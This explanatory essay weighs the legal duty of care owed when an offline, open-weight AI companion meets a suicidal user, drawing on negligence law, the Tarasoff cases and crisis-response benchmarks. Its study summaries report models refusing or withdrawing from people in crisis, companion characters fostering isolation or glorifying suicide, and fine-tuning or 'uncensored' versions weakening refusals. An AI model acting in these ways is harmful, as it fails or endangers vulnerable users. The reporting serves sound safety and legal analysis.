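# Who carries the duty of care when a locally run AI companion meets a user in crisis

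## Identifying the people behind a locally run companion

An AI companion is a chatbot that someone uses for friendship, romance or emotional support. Most people who have one use a hosted companion, whose model runs on a company's servers, so the company can see the conversation and act on it. A locally run companion works entirely on the user's own computer or phone. It uses an open-weight model, a language model whose weights (the numbers set during training) anyone can download and run. If a user becomes suicidal while talking to a locally run companion, no company can see the conversation, although several people and organisations helped shape what appears on the screen. The legal question is which of them owed the user a duty of care, meaning an obligation to take reasonable care not to cause harm to others, or sometimes to prevent it.

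In an ordinary set-up, a man browses a public site that hosts model files, such as Hugging Face, and picks a model that a large company released and a volunteer then tuned for role-play. He opens the file in a free chat program, loads a character that a stranger wrote, a patient girlfriend called Mara, and disconnects from the internet. Mara works just as well offline. Some weeks later, he types that he wants to die.

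### Following the file

The model developer, the organisation that trained the original model and released its weights, made the most fundamental choices. It chose the training text, how to train the model to answer a person in distress, what tests to run, if any, and the licence terms. It can know the results of those tests and roughly how many people have downloaded the model, but it cannot know that this man exists. Its practical control ends at the first download. *Open AI in the Wild* (Lee, Howison and colleagues, 2026) repeats a common observation that open models have no "undo button". The developer can publish a better version later, but the copy on the man's disk stays as it is. The licence still applies after the download, but the developer can enforce it only against breaches it hears about.

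The next party is the fine-tuner, anyone who trains a released model further and publishes the result. A fine-tuner controls the extra training data and the description on the download page and, unlike the developer, usually knows what this version is for. That control mostly ends at upload, since the fine-tuner can delete the page but not the copies people have already downloaded.

"The fine-tuner" may also be several people. Lee and colleagues analysed 134 posts and 2,270 comments written between March 2023 and January 2025 on r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum for people who run models themselves. One member published a fine-tuned model called WizardVicunaLM but could not afford to train larger versions. Others donated computing power, trained versions with 7, 13 and 30 billion parameters, and shared them in compressed form. Compression, or quantization, stores each weight less precisely so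 that the file fits on home hardware. Lee and colleagues found that volunteers often released compressed files without any standard evaluation, so users could not tell how they compared with the originals. Compressing a model involves no training, but it produces a different file from the one the developer tested. A developer's good result on a suicide-related test is therefore weaker evidence about the man's copy than about the original.

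The hosting site is a distributor, as are app stores and device sellers. Its operator controls how a file appears in search results, what age label and warnings it carries, and whether it stays listed. The operator can see which files are popular and, if a visitor logged in, which account downloaded them, but has no control over a copy once the download finishes. Removing a file reduces future downloads from that site, though some forum members predicted that people would then turn to less trustworthy channels.

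The app maker wrote the program the man uses to load the model and talk to it. It is closer to the conversation than anyone else in the chain, because its code runs while he types. It decided what the screen shows, which settings are the defaults, and whether anything checks his messages for signs of crisis. It can know only what the program sends back, and a disconnected program sends nothing. Once the man stops installing updates, the app maker can no longer change anything, but its earlier decisions still affect his conversations every evening. A program can also have more than one author. A forum member split off KoboldCpp from llama.cpp, a widely used engine for running models at home, because the original kept breaking compatibility with older files.

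The character author wrote Mara, a page or two of text with a name, a history, a manner of speaking and some instructions, perhaps including one never to step out of the role. This author did not change the model's weights and does not know who uses the text. The author loses control of the text once somebody copies it, and the man can rewrite any line of his copy.

The man controls everything else. He can edit Mara, swap the model, delete the history, or reconnect. He is also the only person who sees the conversation and the one whose safety is at stake, and in a crisis he may be unable to use the control he has. One person can also fill several of these roles. Many hobbyists write their own characters, and a few train their own models, which leaves fewer other people to hold responsible.

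### What disappears when the connection does

The operator of a hosted companion is in a very different position. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, a 2026 study of teenagers who over-rely on companions, describes users as emotionally invested while the company controls access, memory, model behaviour and data storage.

Browning (2026), a retired Texas appeals judge, writes in *Stealing Hearts, and Data* that such companies gather mood and behavioural information, text, voice, personal preferences and images. He presents this as a privacy problem, and it is one, but any attempt to help a user also depends on this data.

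With that material a company can run software that flags a dangerous message, and show a crisis referral, a message directing the user to a crisis line or other human help. It can have an employee read the exchange, alert a contact whom the user named in advance, or call the authorities with whatever it knows about the user's identity and location. Afterwards it can study the log and change the model for everybody. Whether a given company does any of this is another matter. Once the man disconnects:

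- No employee can read the exchange, then or later, unless someone recovers it from his device.
- Nobody can alert a contact or call the authorities on the strength of it.
- Nobody can correct the model or the program until he installs something new.
- Automatic detection and an on-screen crisis referral can still work, but only if somebody built them in before he disconnected.

Plenty of arrangements fall between these two, and people call many of them "local".

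| Arrangement | Who could see the conversation | Who can still change the companion |
|---|---|---|
| Fully offline | The user | The user |
| Local app that fetches updates | The user; the app maker, if the app sends data back | The app maker, at each update |
| Home server | The user; whoever administers the server | That administrator |
| Rented server running an open-weight model | The user; potentially the rental company | The user; the rental company can switch the machine off |
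| Local chat program connected to a company's model | The company running the model | That company, at any time |
| Device with a built-in model | The user; the device maker, if data leaves the device | The device maker, through system updates |

A local chat program connected to a company's model causes the most confusion, because everything the user can see is on their own machine. In *When AI Companions Disappear*, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) found Chinese users explaining the difference to one another. One warned that a companion built around a company's model could still vanish when the company withdrew access. A court should establish early where the model ran, because that determines whether anyone besides the user could have known about the crisis. A home server can involve a parent or partner who has access to the logs and knows the user personally. The maker of a device with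 a built-in model may hold several roles at once, having trained the model, supplied it and kept a way to change it.

### How many people do this, and why

Nobody has published a count of locally run companions. The available figures measure neighbouring things.

*The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), from Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, reports a May 2026 survey in which 27% of US adult internet users said they use AI for social, emotional or personal purposes. This broad definition includes people who chat with a bot for amusement. Only 9% of the group reported romantic chat, or about 2% of adult internet users. The published results list only hosted services, including ChatGPT at 83% and Character.AI at 8%, so the survey gives no estimate of local use.

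*State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) attributes about 52% of open-weight model traffic to role-play, a figure that is often quoted. The data come from OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to models running on various companies' servers, and the researchers work for OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. They counted tokens, the fragments of text that models process, so one person with a long nightly story outweighs many who ask short questions. The categories rest on a sample of roughly 0.25% of prompts from users who opted in, and "role-play" includes games and adult content as well as companionship. The main limitation is that the data cover only hosted traffic. The paper notes that small models are the ones people most often run for themselves, where OpenRouter can't record their use. The figure is good evidence that people want open-weight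 models for playing characters, but it gives almost no indication of how many do so offline.

People's reasons for running models locally, which include privacy, are better documented than the number who do so. Members of r/LocalLLaMA said they did not want to send personal data to a company, and one described using a model in therapy work that had to stay local to protect patients. In the Elon survey, only 31% expressed complete or a lot of trust that their chats were private, and 39% had told AI things they would not tell other people. One respondent called AI a place to vent suicidal feelings "without fear of judgment or action". This should concern anyone drafting a duty to intervene, because this person could disclose those feelings partly because no one would intervene.

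Fewer restrictions also draw people to local models. Lee and colleagues found members who resented the safety filters of commercial models and sought out "uncensored" versions for horror fiction and erotic role-play. *Large Language Lovers* (2026), an interview study of people in relationships with AI, found that many participants responded to model changes and new guardrails by moving their companions to other services, and one moved to local models. A single case is weak evidence, but it suggests that stricter duties on companies that host companions could send an unknown number of users to places where those duties have no effect.

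The wish for permanence may be the strongest motive for running a companion locally. In the Reddit community studied in *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025), coping with model updates and loss made up 16.73% of discussion. *The AI Amplifier Effect* (2026) adds that a relationship with a hosted companion can also end because of a policy change, a shutdown or a price rise.

Character Technologies, which owns Character.AI, one of the best-known hosted companions, filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026, according to the court notice in its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). KQED reported in *Your Chatbot Just Went Bankrupt. What Happens Now to Your User Data?* (2026) that the platform had about 12 million monthly users, at least 2 million of them children. The chief executive blamed legal costs, the struggle to become profitable, and investors' worries about litigation.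 A week after the filing, the blogger EshAlora concluded in *What is left of an AI companion when its company goes bankrupt?* (2026) that a lasting companion requires model weights on one's own drive.

The platform will probably survive. On 2 December the company named Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC the winning bidder, at over $32 million (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). The buyer would get adults' accounts, characters and chat histories, but not under-18 accounts or their data. That exclusion came after 42 state attorneys general tried to block the sale over children's privacy, as Dupré (2026) reported in November in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*. The court has yet to approve the deal, and a hearing is set for 7 and 8 December. The company also sought to sell its assets free of existing claims as far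 as bankruptcy law allows, so a hosted operator, too, can become hard to collect from.

Running a companion locally preserves it less reliably than advocates promise. Yuan and colleagues followed users as many Chinese companions were withdrawn around the time new national rules took effect on 15 July 2026. Users could not reliably use saved conversations to restore a companion they recognised, and when someone recommended rebuilding locally, one person replied, "I do not have a computer". When local operation does succeed, it preserves the companion's faults along with its personality, so a model that answers badly when its user mentions suicide will continue to do so.

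### Negligence, and the difference between harming and not rescuing

Negligence is the branch of US law that most often makes people pay for harm they caused through carelessness. Suppose the man dies and his family sues the fine-tuner. They must prove four things, each more likely than not:

- **Duty.** The law required this fine-tuner to take care for the safety of people in the man's position. Judges usually decide this point.
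- **Breach.** The fine-tuner did less than a reasonable person would have done, for instance by publishing a model for intimate role-play without checking how it responds to talk of suicide.
- **Causation.** Had the fine-tuner taken care, the man would probably not have died, and his death is the kind of harm that made the conduct careless in the first place.
- **Damage.** Someone suffered an injury that the law compensates. A reckless release that hurts nobody supports no claim.

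Locally run companions raise the most difficulty on the question of duty, because US law treats causing harm very differently from failing to prevent it. A person whose actions create a risk of physical injury must ordinarily take reasonable care, but a stranger who comes across someone in danger ordinarily has no duty to help. For example, a strong swimmer who sees a child drowning in a pond is not liable for doing nothing, unless the swimmer caused the danger or has a special relationship with the child, such as being a parent.

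The line between acting carelessly and failing to rescue is less clear than it sounds. A driver who fails to brake has, in a sense, only omitted something, but no court would call that a failure to rescue the pedestrian, because the driver was already doing something dangerous and braking is part of doing it carefully. The family can argue similarly that an app maker whose program shows no crisis referral has been careless in supplying a product built for emotional confidences. The app maker will answer that the man's despair came from elsewhere and that it had no more obligation to rescue him than the maker of a paper diary would have. The family's argument is much more persuasive if the companion's replies encouraged him to die, since the product then arguably added to the danger. The app maker is in a better position if the companion gave a bland reply that missed the signs.

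In the fully offline set-up, everyone except the man had finished acting before the crisis began, so they could not have noticed his message and sent help. They could still be responsible for building, tuning or supplying the companion carelessly, because they made those decisions while they had control.

Some European countries, including France and Germany, make it a crime not to help a person in danger when one could do so without serious risk. Those laws require knowledge of the emergency, so they could apply far more easily to a relative who reads the messages on a home server than to a developer who never sees them.

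## Testing what open-weight models say to a user in crisis

A family suing a fine-tuner has to show what reasonable care would have involved, and the obvious candidate is testing how the model answers a suicidal user. Researchers have run many such tests since 2025, several of them on open-weight models. The share of replies they fault ranges from under 1% to over 60%, largely because they count different kinds of bad reply.

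### Three ways to fail the same person

When the man tells Mara that he wants to die, the reply can give harmful help, meaning information or advice that makes an attempt easier or more dangerous. It can encourage his despair by agreeing that nothing will improve or telling him that only Mara understands him. Or it can withdraw from the conversation by changing the subject, reciting that Mara can't discuss this, or giving a phone number and nothing else. A single reply can do more than one of these.

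Many safety tests report a refusal rate, the share of dangerous requests that a model declines. This is a fair measure of how often a model gives harmful help, but it does not show whether the model encourages despair, because a user who says he is worthless has not made a request that the model could refuse. The refusal rate also counts it as a success when a model declines a request and then withdraws from the user.

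*DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) found that Anthropic's hosted model Claude Fable 5 returned an empty final reply in 7.5% of attempts. Empty replies were most common when the simulated user was becoming agitated (34.2%) and rare when the user disclosed a suicide plan (0.8%). A refusal test would pass all of these empty replies. The researchers traced them to a filter somewhere on the serving side, and filters of that kind do not come with downloaded weights. A test run through a company's server may therefore measure a different system from the one a user runs locally.

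Even tests designed around role-play can miss how a model responds to a user in crisis. *Persistent Personas?* (2025) tested seven models, six of them open-weight with 4 to 49 billion parameters, in long dialogues in character. For safety it used XSTest, a set of dangerous requests mixed with harmless ones that sound dangerous, and counted how often the model refused each kind. These counts help show whether playing a character makes a model less likely to refuse, but they don't measure how the character responds to despair.

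### How often replies do active harm

*Between Help and Harm* (Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on about 2,000 messages from public mental health datasets, sending each message to each model three times. Another model then graded the replies from 1 (harmful) to 5 (fully appropriate), using criteria that psychologists and people with experience of mental illness had helped to write. A reply to a suicidal message gets a 1 if it gives harmful help or encourages despair, and a 2 if it ignores the disclosure or changes the subject.

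| Model | Downloadable weights | Harmful replies to suicidal thoughts | Harmful replies to self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-nano | No | 0.35% | 1.20% |
| deepseek-v3.2 | Yes | 0.96% | 1.92% |
| gpt-4o-mini | No | 1.14% | 2.88% |
| llama-4-scout | Yes | 2.19% | 4.80% |
| grok-4-fast | No | 6.40% | 17.51% |

The two open-weight models fall in the middle of the group, so publishing the weights does not in itself make a model worse at responding to a user in crisis. Even a small risk per reply can add up, because a companion's user may raise suicide many times. If each reply independently had llama-4-scout's 2.19% risk of being harmful, a user who sent thirty suicidal messages would have an almost even chance of getting at least one harmful answer. Replies in a real conversation are not independent, and the study doesn't show whether that raises or lowers the risk, because each model was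 given one message with no history.

The grader, gpt-4o-mini, was also one of the five models under test. Its grades came within one point of the human experts' grade 84.2% of the time, while two experts came that close to each other 95.3% of the time. The grader is good enough to separate grok-4-fast from gpt-5-nano, but I would not want a case to depend on the gap between 0.96% and 1.14%.

Questions written to elicit dangerous answers produce much higher rates. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) put ten prompts about suicide and self-harm to each model 100 times. They judged 12.5% of replies from DeepSeek V3 harmful and 12.7% from Kimi K2, both open-weight models. Hosted models did no better as a group, with GPT-5 at 12% and GPT-5.1 at 44%. When the tester added an innocent-sounding pretext, the share of harmful replies rose to 29.6% for DeepSeek V3 and 58.1%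 for Kimi K2. Yet the same models scored close to 100% on SimpleSafetyTests, an older set of plainly unsafe requests, so a developer could quote that score truthfully and still mislead a buyer about a model's safety.

Ash, a chatbot built for mental health support, had the lowest rate in the study, 0.4%. Four of the six authors work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash. They have an interest in Ash comparing well with the other models, so the DeepSeek and Kimi figures deserve some caution as well as Ash's, although the prompts came from an outside group, the Center for Countering Digital Hate.

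### Noticing the crisis and doing too little

A reply can avoid active harm and still be of little use. Rein and colleagues at the data company Scale AI built DistressBench to measure how useful replies are. Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user's side of 718 conversations, most of them no longer than three messages. For each conversation, a clinician decided on a list of things a good reply should do, such as naming the danger, calming the situation or pointing to a suitable service, and gave each item a weight from 1 to 20. The score is the weight of the items the reply satisfies divided by the total weight. If a list has items weighted 20, 12 and 8, a reply that satisfies the first and last scores 28 out of 40, or 70%.

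The best of the 25 models scored 88.4%, and the median score was 71.4%. Reference replies revised by clinicians scored 98.7%, but the clinicians, unlike the models, could see the list of items being scored. Their result shows that the items are achievable, but it doesn't show how a therapist would do without seeing the list. Three AI judges scored the replies using the lists and agreed with individual clinicians slightly more often than the clinicians agreed with one another.

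The ranking mixes open-weight and hosted models. Four with downloadable weights show the spread:

- GLM-5 scored 71.2%, almost exactly the median.
- GPT-OSS 120B scored 63.7%.
- Mistral Large 3 scored 58.8%.
- Llama 4 Maverick came last of all 25, with 41.2%.

Maverick's main weakness was identifying the crisis, where it satisfied only 20.2% of the items, against a median of 82.5%. It also wrote the shortest replies, which may exaggerate its deficit somewhat, because longer replies tend to score better on this test. All four models are too large for a phone or an ordinary laptop. But Meta's Muse Glimmer 30B, far smaller than any of them, came third with 80.6%, so size is not decisive.

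The median pass rate across models was 94.5% for avoiding harmful content and 98.2% for avoiding moralising, but only 46.0% for de-escalation. Even when models fully recognised the crisis, they missed at least one recommended step towards outside help in 35.3% of conversations. The researchers examined 200 of the conversations with a missed step and found that 94.5% still offered some route to human help, though often a generic one where the clinician had wanted something specific.

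For a negligence claim, the best results may matter more than the median. The leading model scored 74.6% on de-escalation, which makes it harder for a developer to argue that nobody could have built something better. But the score doesn't show whether a hobbyist with one graphics card could have done so.

Testing whether a model withdraws over the course of a conversation requires a different study design. In *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, Judd, Vaz and colleagues (2025) recruited 43 US therapists and trainees to test OLMo-2-32b, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Each participant played fictional clients who disclosed seven risk factors one message at a time, including hopelessness, a past suicide attempt and past suicidal thoughts. Participants worded the disclosures themselves and coded each reply before sending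 the next message, for a total of 829 replies.

OLMo almost always expressed empathy and urged the client to seek support. It named a specific service in 41% of replies and invited the client to keep talking about the problem in 14%. These invitations became rarer as the conversation went on, while the model became more likely to name the risk explicitly. For a message about past self-harm without suicidal intent, the estimated chance of an invitation at the seventh message was 0.8%, which was 16% of the chance at the first. A test that measured only risk recognition would have shown an improvement and missed the decline in invitations.

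One weakness of the design is that each message added a risk factor, so the seventh message was always both the most alarming and the latest. The invitations may have faded because risk accumulated, as Judd and colleagues suggest, or simply because the conversation grew longer. Either cause would matter to someone who confides in a companion every night, but each would need a different fix. The study also tested only one model, in five of the 5,040 possible orders of disclosure, and as an assistant rather than a companion character.

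### Why models refuse, and what happens when they engage

In *Risk and Refusal*, Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026) tested whether making models refuse less would fix the problem of withdrawal. They gave eight models roughly 3,200 social media posts about suicide or self-harm. An AI judge checked each reply for refusal and, separately, for 29 possible faults, such as ignoring the disclosure, giving false information or agreeing uncritically with a harmful belief.

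Phi-4-mini, which is small enough to run on a phone, refused or deflected 21% to 28% of posts, depending on the dataset. Llama-3.1-8B, a popular size for home use, refused or deflected 10% to 19%. Most of the other models hardly ever refused. Faulty replies were far more widespread than refusals. On posts from a Reddit forum for suicidal people, the judge found at least one fault in 18% to 64% of replies, depending on the model.

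The researchers then identified the internal pattern that appears when the open-weight models refuse ordinary harmful requests. They used no examples about suicide to find it, yet it also predicted which suicidal posts Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.1-8B would refuse. Training models to refuse harmful requests therefore seems to teach some of them to refuse people in crisis as well.

Telling the models that a post expressed suicidal thoughts made them more likely to engage, but their replies were often poor. Llama-3.1-8B's refusals on the Reddit posts fell from 12.9% to 1.2%, while the share of its replies with a fault rose from 55.5% to 71.8%. Some models began offering irrelevant or unreliable support services, or urging drastic steps that the post did not warrant. A lonely user may be worse off if a model confidently refers him to a service that can't help him than if it refuses to answer.

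Written guidance from clinicians worked much better. It covered how to acknowledge the disclosure, ask about immediate safety and direct the person to support, and it significantly reduced faults in 22 of 24 comparisons. With the guidance and the label together, faults fell to between 1.9% and 3.3% on the Reddit posts. The guidance is text placed before the user's message, so it requires no retraining. These results may overstate the improvement, because the guidance covers some of the same things the judge looks for and each test ended after one reply.

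### Characters and long conversations

Most of these studies tested a helpful assistant answering a stranger, not a character like Mara.

Liao, Li and colleagues (2026) come closer to that situation in *CompanionSafe*. They created 1,300 pairs, each with a simulated user and a companion character suited to that user's circumstances, and ran separate conversations of one, three, five and seven exchanges for each pair. The model playing the companion saw only the character description and the conversation. A judge marked a conversation unsafe if the companion showed the harmful behaviour that the scenario was built to provoke.

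| Open-weight model playing the companion | Unsafe after one exchange | Unsafe after seven |
|---|---|---|
| MiMo V2.6 Pro | 2.7% | 9.9% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 3.7% | 9.6% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 2.6% | 18.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 12.0% | 39.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 23.0% | 57.9% |

These rates pool thirteen kinds of harm, including self-harm, manipulation and infidelity, so they are not rates of failure in a suicidal crisis. The simulated user also deliberately pressed for the bad behaviour, but the comparisons are still informative. Of the seven-exchange dialogues that went wrong, 84% went wrong only after the companion's first reply, so a developer who tests only opening replies will miss most failures of this type. Failure rates by the seventh exchange also differed roughly sixfold depending on the base model, which a fine-tuner chooses before doing any training.

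*The Assistant Axis* (2026) describes one such conversation, in which a user confided in Qwen 3 32B about a traumatic experience and grew steadily more isolated. The model's character drifted away from the assistant it was trained to be. It presented itself as the one listener who would always be there, supported the user's plan to cut off contact with the world, and missed what may have been an allusion to suicide. A single illustrative conversation doesn't show how often this happens. But Mara's character description makes the model a devoted companion from the first message, so it starts closer to the role Qwen drifted into.

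The most detailed crisis test of companion products, *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026), covers hosted ones. It used 960 simulated conversations of 20 exchanges each, spread across Character.AI, Replika and four general chatbots. The simulated users were either having suicidal thoughts or actively planning suicide. The companion apps averaged 15.1 harmful behaviours per conversation. The general chatbots averaged 5.0, ranging from 1.4 for Claude Sonnet 5 to 12.0 for Grok 4.3. When the user was planning suicide, the companion apps more often glorified it or moved the user closer to acting. The apps and chatbots differ in their underlying models as well as their characters and design, so the study can't show how much of the gap comes from companionship itself. Still, the gap means that a reassuring result for a general chatbot is little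 guarantee that a companion is safe.

### Small, compressed and retrained copies

People who run models at home tend to use small ones, which miss more signs of crisis. *CRADLE Bench* (2025) tested whether models could recognise different kinds of crisis in text that clinicians had labelled. Llama-3.1-8B caught 81.5% of cases of current, active suicidal thoughts, and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model caught 90.7%. Qwen3-8B caught only 55.6%, and the 14-billion version 79.6%. Larger models did better in all four model families that the benchmark compared at different sizes. It tested recognition, which is easier to score than replies, but a model that misses the signs of a crisis is unlikely to reply well.

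The effect of compression is harder to assess. *Menta* (2025) shows that an iPhone can run heavily compressed models. The three it tested each took up about 2.3 to 2.4 gigabytes, but their task was to predict a person's mental state from text, not to hold a conversation. *An Offline Mobile Conversational Agent for Mental Health Support* (2025) describes EmoSApp, a retrained and compressed model with about a billion parameters that offers emotional support offline on a phone. Students compared it with another compressed model and rated qualities such as fluency and whether it understood their problem. They chose their own topics, so their ratings can't show how EmoSApp would answer someone who was suicidal.

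Further training can weaken a model's built-in refusals, even when the new training text is harmless and the fine-tuner does not intend to weaken them. The loss can be slight or nearly complete, depending on the text and the amount of training. This general finding concerns requests for harmful help, and does not establish how much a romance or role-play fine-tune changes a model's tendency to encourage despair or to withdraw. An expert witness would need to test the particular model file before giving a figure for that change.

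Fine-tuners who deliberately produce "uncensored" versions have more specific warning. When Goel and colleagues suppressed refusal in Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.1-8B, faulty replies became more common in five of six comparisons, and the models named the risk of suicide less often in all six. The researchers altered the models' internal activity at runtime instead of retraining them, so the comparison with fine-tuning is imperfect. Still, the results are evidence against assuming that removing refusals makes a model a franker and more attentive listener.

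Training can also reduce harmful responses. Ash was trained on psychotherapy records and expert-annotated examples, and its 0.4% harmful rate was measured without the separate crisis detector that its users get. Even allowing for the makers' interest in the result, it suggests that a fine-tuner's choice of training data matters a great deal.

None of these studies tested a set-up like the man's, in which a compressed role-play fine-tune plays a character offline to a user in crisis. If anyone has published such a test, it is hard to find. The closest evidence comes from studies of the set-up's separate parts, and nobody can combine those results into a failure rate for Mara.

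### What a simulated user leaves out

Researchers can't ethically put suicidal people in front of an untested companion, so they write the user's messages themselves or have another model play the part. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026) used Gemini-2.5-Flash as its simulated user, partly because it stayed in role on dark subjects without refusing or bringing up helplines. That is sensible for a test, but a simulated user that carries on after a cold reply hides the main danger of a companion withdrawing, which is that a real user may close the program and tell nobody else.

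It is also uncertain whether high scores reflect good care. Rein and colleagues asked clinicians whether they would send particular replies to a user, and their answers were only weakly related to the scores. The clinicians agreed little with one another on that question, or on whether an individual reply partway through a conversation was safe, so the researchers dropped their planned measure of turn-by-turn decline. Opposing experts in a lawsuit could disagree just as much, in good faith, about the same chat log.

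Real users also express themselves in ways that test writers don't anticipate. Stamatis and colleagues describe a user who had worked out a private code with Ash, in which shapes stood for self-harm and colours for how close the user was to acting. Ash's separate crisis detector missed the later coded messages, though the conversational model decoded them and offered crisis resources. The researchers found this by auditing 20,000 real conversations from users who had agreed to share their data, and they recommend such audits alongside simulated tests. Researchers could audit conversations with offline companions only if users, or their families after a death, handed over the records.

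## Reading the therapist cases: confidentiality, warning and suicide

One respondent to the Elon survey valued AI as a place to vent suicidal feelings without anyone acting on them. Therapists' patients want a similar assurance, and US law mostly gives it to them. But courts have spent fifty years deciding when a therapist must break a confidence to save a life. Lawyers on both sides of a case about an AI companion will cite those decisions, because no other part of the law deals as fully with a listener who learns that somebody may die.

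### What a therapist must keep secret

Confidentiality forbids a therapist to tell other people what a patient says. Privilege lets the patient keep the conversation out of court, even when it would help a judge or jury find the truth.

The leading case on privilege arose from a 1991 shooting in which Mary Lu Redmond, an Illinois police officer, killed Ricky Allen. Redmond said Allen was about to stab another man, but his relatives testified that he was unarmed. Redmond afterwards had about fifty counselling sessions with a licensed social worker, and Allen's family, who were suing her, asked for the notes of those sessions. She and the social worker refused to produce them, even when the trial judge ordered it. The judge told the jurors they could assume the notes would have hurt Redmond's case, and they awarded the family $545,000.

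The award did not stand, because the majority in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Jaffee v. Redmond* (1996) held that federal courts cannot force a licensed psychotherapist to reveal what a patient said in treatment. A physician can often work from an examination and test results, but a psychotherapist depends on what the patient is willing to say, and the possibility of disclosure may keep the patient quiet. The majority thought that courts would lose little evidence, since a patient who feared disclosure would never have made the damaging statement. It also refused to let judges weigh privacy against the need for evidence case by case, because a patient has to know beforehand whether the conversation will stay confidential.

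Justice Scalia wrote in dissent that for most of history people took their troubles to parents, friends and bartenders, and no court gave those listeners a privilege. He also asked how psychotherapy had thrived before the privilege existed if patients needed that privilege so badly. The majority had no data to answer him. The majority's rule protects conversations with licensed professionals, so it doesn't cover a chat log from a companion, however intimate the contents.

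Even for professionals, the privilege has a limit. The U.S. Supreme Court said in a footnote that it did not doubt that the privilege must give way in some situations, such as when only a therapist's disclosure can avert a serious threat of harm "to the patient or to others". Federal courts have since disagreed about what the footnote means. According to the evidence treatise chapter *Psychotherapist-Patient Privilege*, some recognise an exception for dangerous patients, while others reply that warning a victim is different from testifying against the patient.

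Outside court, the main federal rule is the privacy regulation under HIPAA, the health privacy statute. As published in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, it lets a health provider disclose patient information to someone reasonably able to prevent or lessen a serious and imminent threat to a person's health or safety. The provider must believe in good faith that the disclosure is necessary for that purpose. The regulation presumes good faith when the provider relies on actual knowledge or on a credible report from someone who appears to know.

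The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which enforces the rule, interprets it broadly. In *What constitutes a “serious and imminent” threat*, HHS promises not to second-guess a professional's good-faith belief that such a threat exists, and it includes threats to the patient as well as to others. The provider may then tell family, friends, caregivers or the police without the patient's permission. Separate HHS guidance extends this to psychotherapy notes, which otherwise get extra protection.

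That part of the HIPAA regulation permits a therapist to contact someone but doesn't require it, and an HHS letter to providers refers them to state law on whether they must. A therapist who stays silent about a suicidal patient may therefore have complied fully with HIPAA and still face a malpractice claim.

### The killing of Tatiana Tarasoff

The duty to act comes largely from one California case. In the summer of 1969 Prosenjit Poddar was an outpatient at the university hospital in Berkeley. He told his psychologist, Lawrence Moore, that he was going to kill a young woman when she returned from Brazil. He did not name her, but Moore could easily have worked out that he meant Tatiana Tarasoff. Moore and two colleagues decided that Poddar should go to a mental hospital for observation, and Moore asked the campus police for help, in person and by letter. Officers detained Poddar, found him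 rational, and let him go when he promised to stay away from her. Moore's superior then asked for the letter back, ordered the destruction of Moore's notes, and told staff to take no further steps to confine Poddar. Nobody warned Tatiana or her parents. Poddar killed her on 27 October, shortly after her return.

Those are her parents' allegations. The trial judge had dismissed their suit before hearing evidence, so the only question on appeal was whether the allegations, if true, could support a claim. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that they could. It did not find that Moore had been negligent, which summaries of the case often omit.

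The court held that a therapist must use reasonable care to protect the intended victim when the therapist determines, or by the standards of the profession should have determined, that a patient seriously threatens violence to another person. People usually call this the duty to warn, and the court's first opinion, in 1974, did require a warning. Psychiatrists objected strongly, the court reheard the case, and its 1976 opinion replaced the duty to warn with a more flexible duty to protect. Depending on the facts, a therapist might meet this duty by warning the victim, telling someone likely to pass the warning on, notifying the police, or taking other steps.

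The court reached this result in several steps:

- The ordinary duty of care depends above all on whether the harm was foreseeable.
- Controlling someone else's conduct, or warning about it, is different. The common law requires it only of a person who has a special relationship with either the dangerous person or the victim.
- Therapist and patient have such a relationship. Moore had never treated Tatiana, but courts had already held doctors liable to people who caught an infection from a patient the doctor had carelessly failed to diagnose.
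- Confidentiality matters, but California's legislature had already made an exception to the privilege for dangerous patients. In the court's words, "The protective privilege ends where the public peril begins."

The American Psychiatric Association and other professional bodies argued that therapists cannot predict violence and are wrong more often than right. The majority answered that the law requires therapists to use the ordinary skill of their profession, so an honest mistake within the range of reasonable opinion is not negligence. It added that a mistaken warning harms the patient much less than a mistaken confinement. This second argument works for a discreet telephone call to a potential victim, but it is weaker where the protective step is a police visit, which can itself end in confinement.

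The campus police won their part of the case. They knew of the threat and had detained Poddar, but the California Supreme Court found that they had no special relationship with him or Tatiana, and so no duty to warn her. An app maker's lawyer could cite that ruling in the maker's defense, since the police knew far more about Poddar than the maker of an offline program learns about its user.

Two judges wrote separate opinions, and both anticipated later developments. Justice Mosk would have limited the duty to therapists who had actually predicted violence. He wrote that asking what they should have predicted would take the law into "the wonderland of clairvoyance." Justice Clark rejected the duty altogether. He expected it to keep potentially violent people away from treatment, make those who came less candid, and destroy the trust that therapy depends on, leading to more violence overall.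 He also expected nervous therapists to have more patients locked up who were harmless.

### Which victims, and whose word

Four years later, the California Supreme Court ruled again on the duty to warn in *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980). The county had released a teenage offender into his mother's care on temporary leave. He had said that if he got out he would kill a young child in the neighbourhood, without saying which. Within a day he murdered a boy who lived a few doors away. The court held that the county had no duty to warn the police, local parents or his mother, because he had not threatened a named or readily identifiable victim.

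Much of the majority's reasoning concerned whether a warning would have worked. The majority thought that parents who received a notice about every released offender would soon ignore them all, and that police with no duty to respond would merely file them. It also quoted a law review calculation in which one person in a thousand will kill and a test sorts killers from non-killers with 95% accuracy. Among 100,000 people, the test flags 95 of the 100 killers but also 4,995 of the 99,900 harmless people, so fewer than one in fifty of those flagged is dangerous. Any software that looks for a rare event in a large number of conversations has the same problem, although talk of suicide is much more common than murder.

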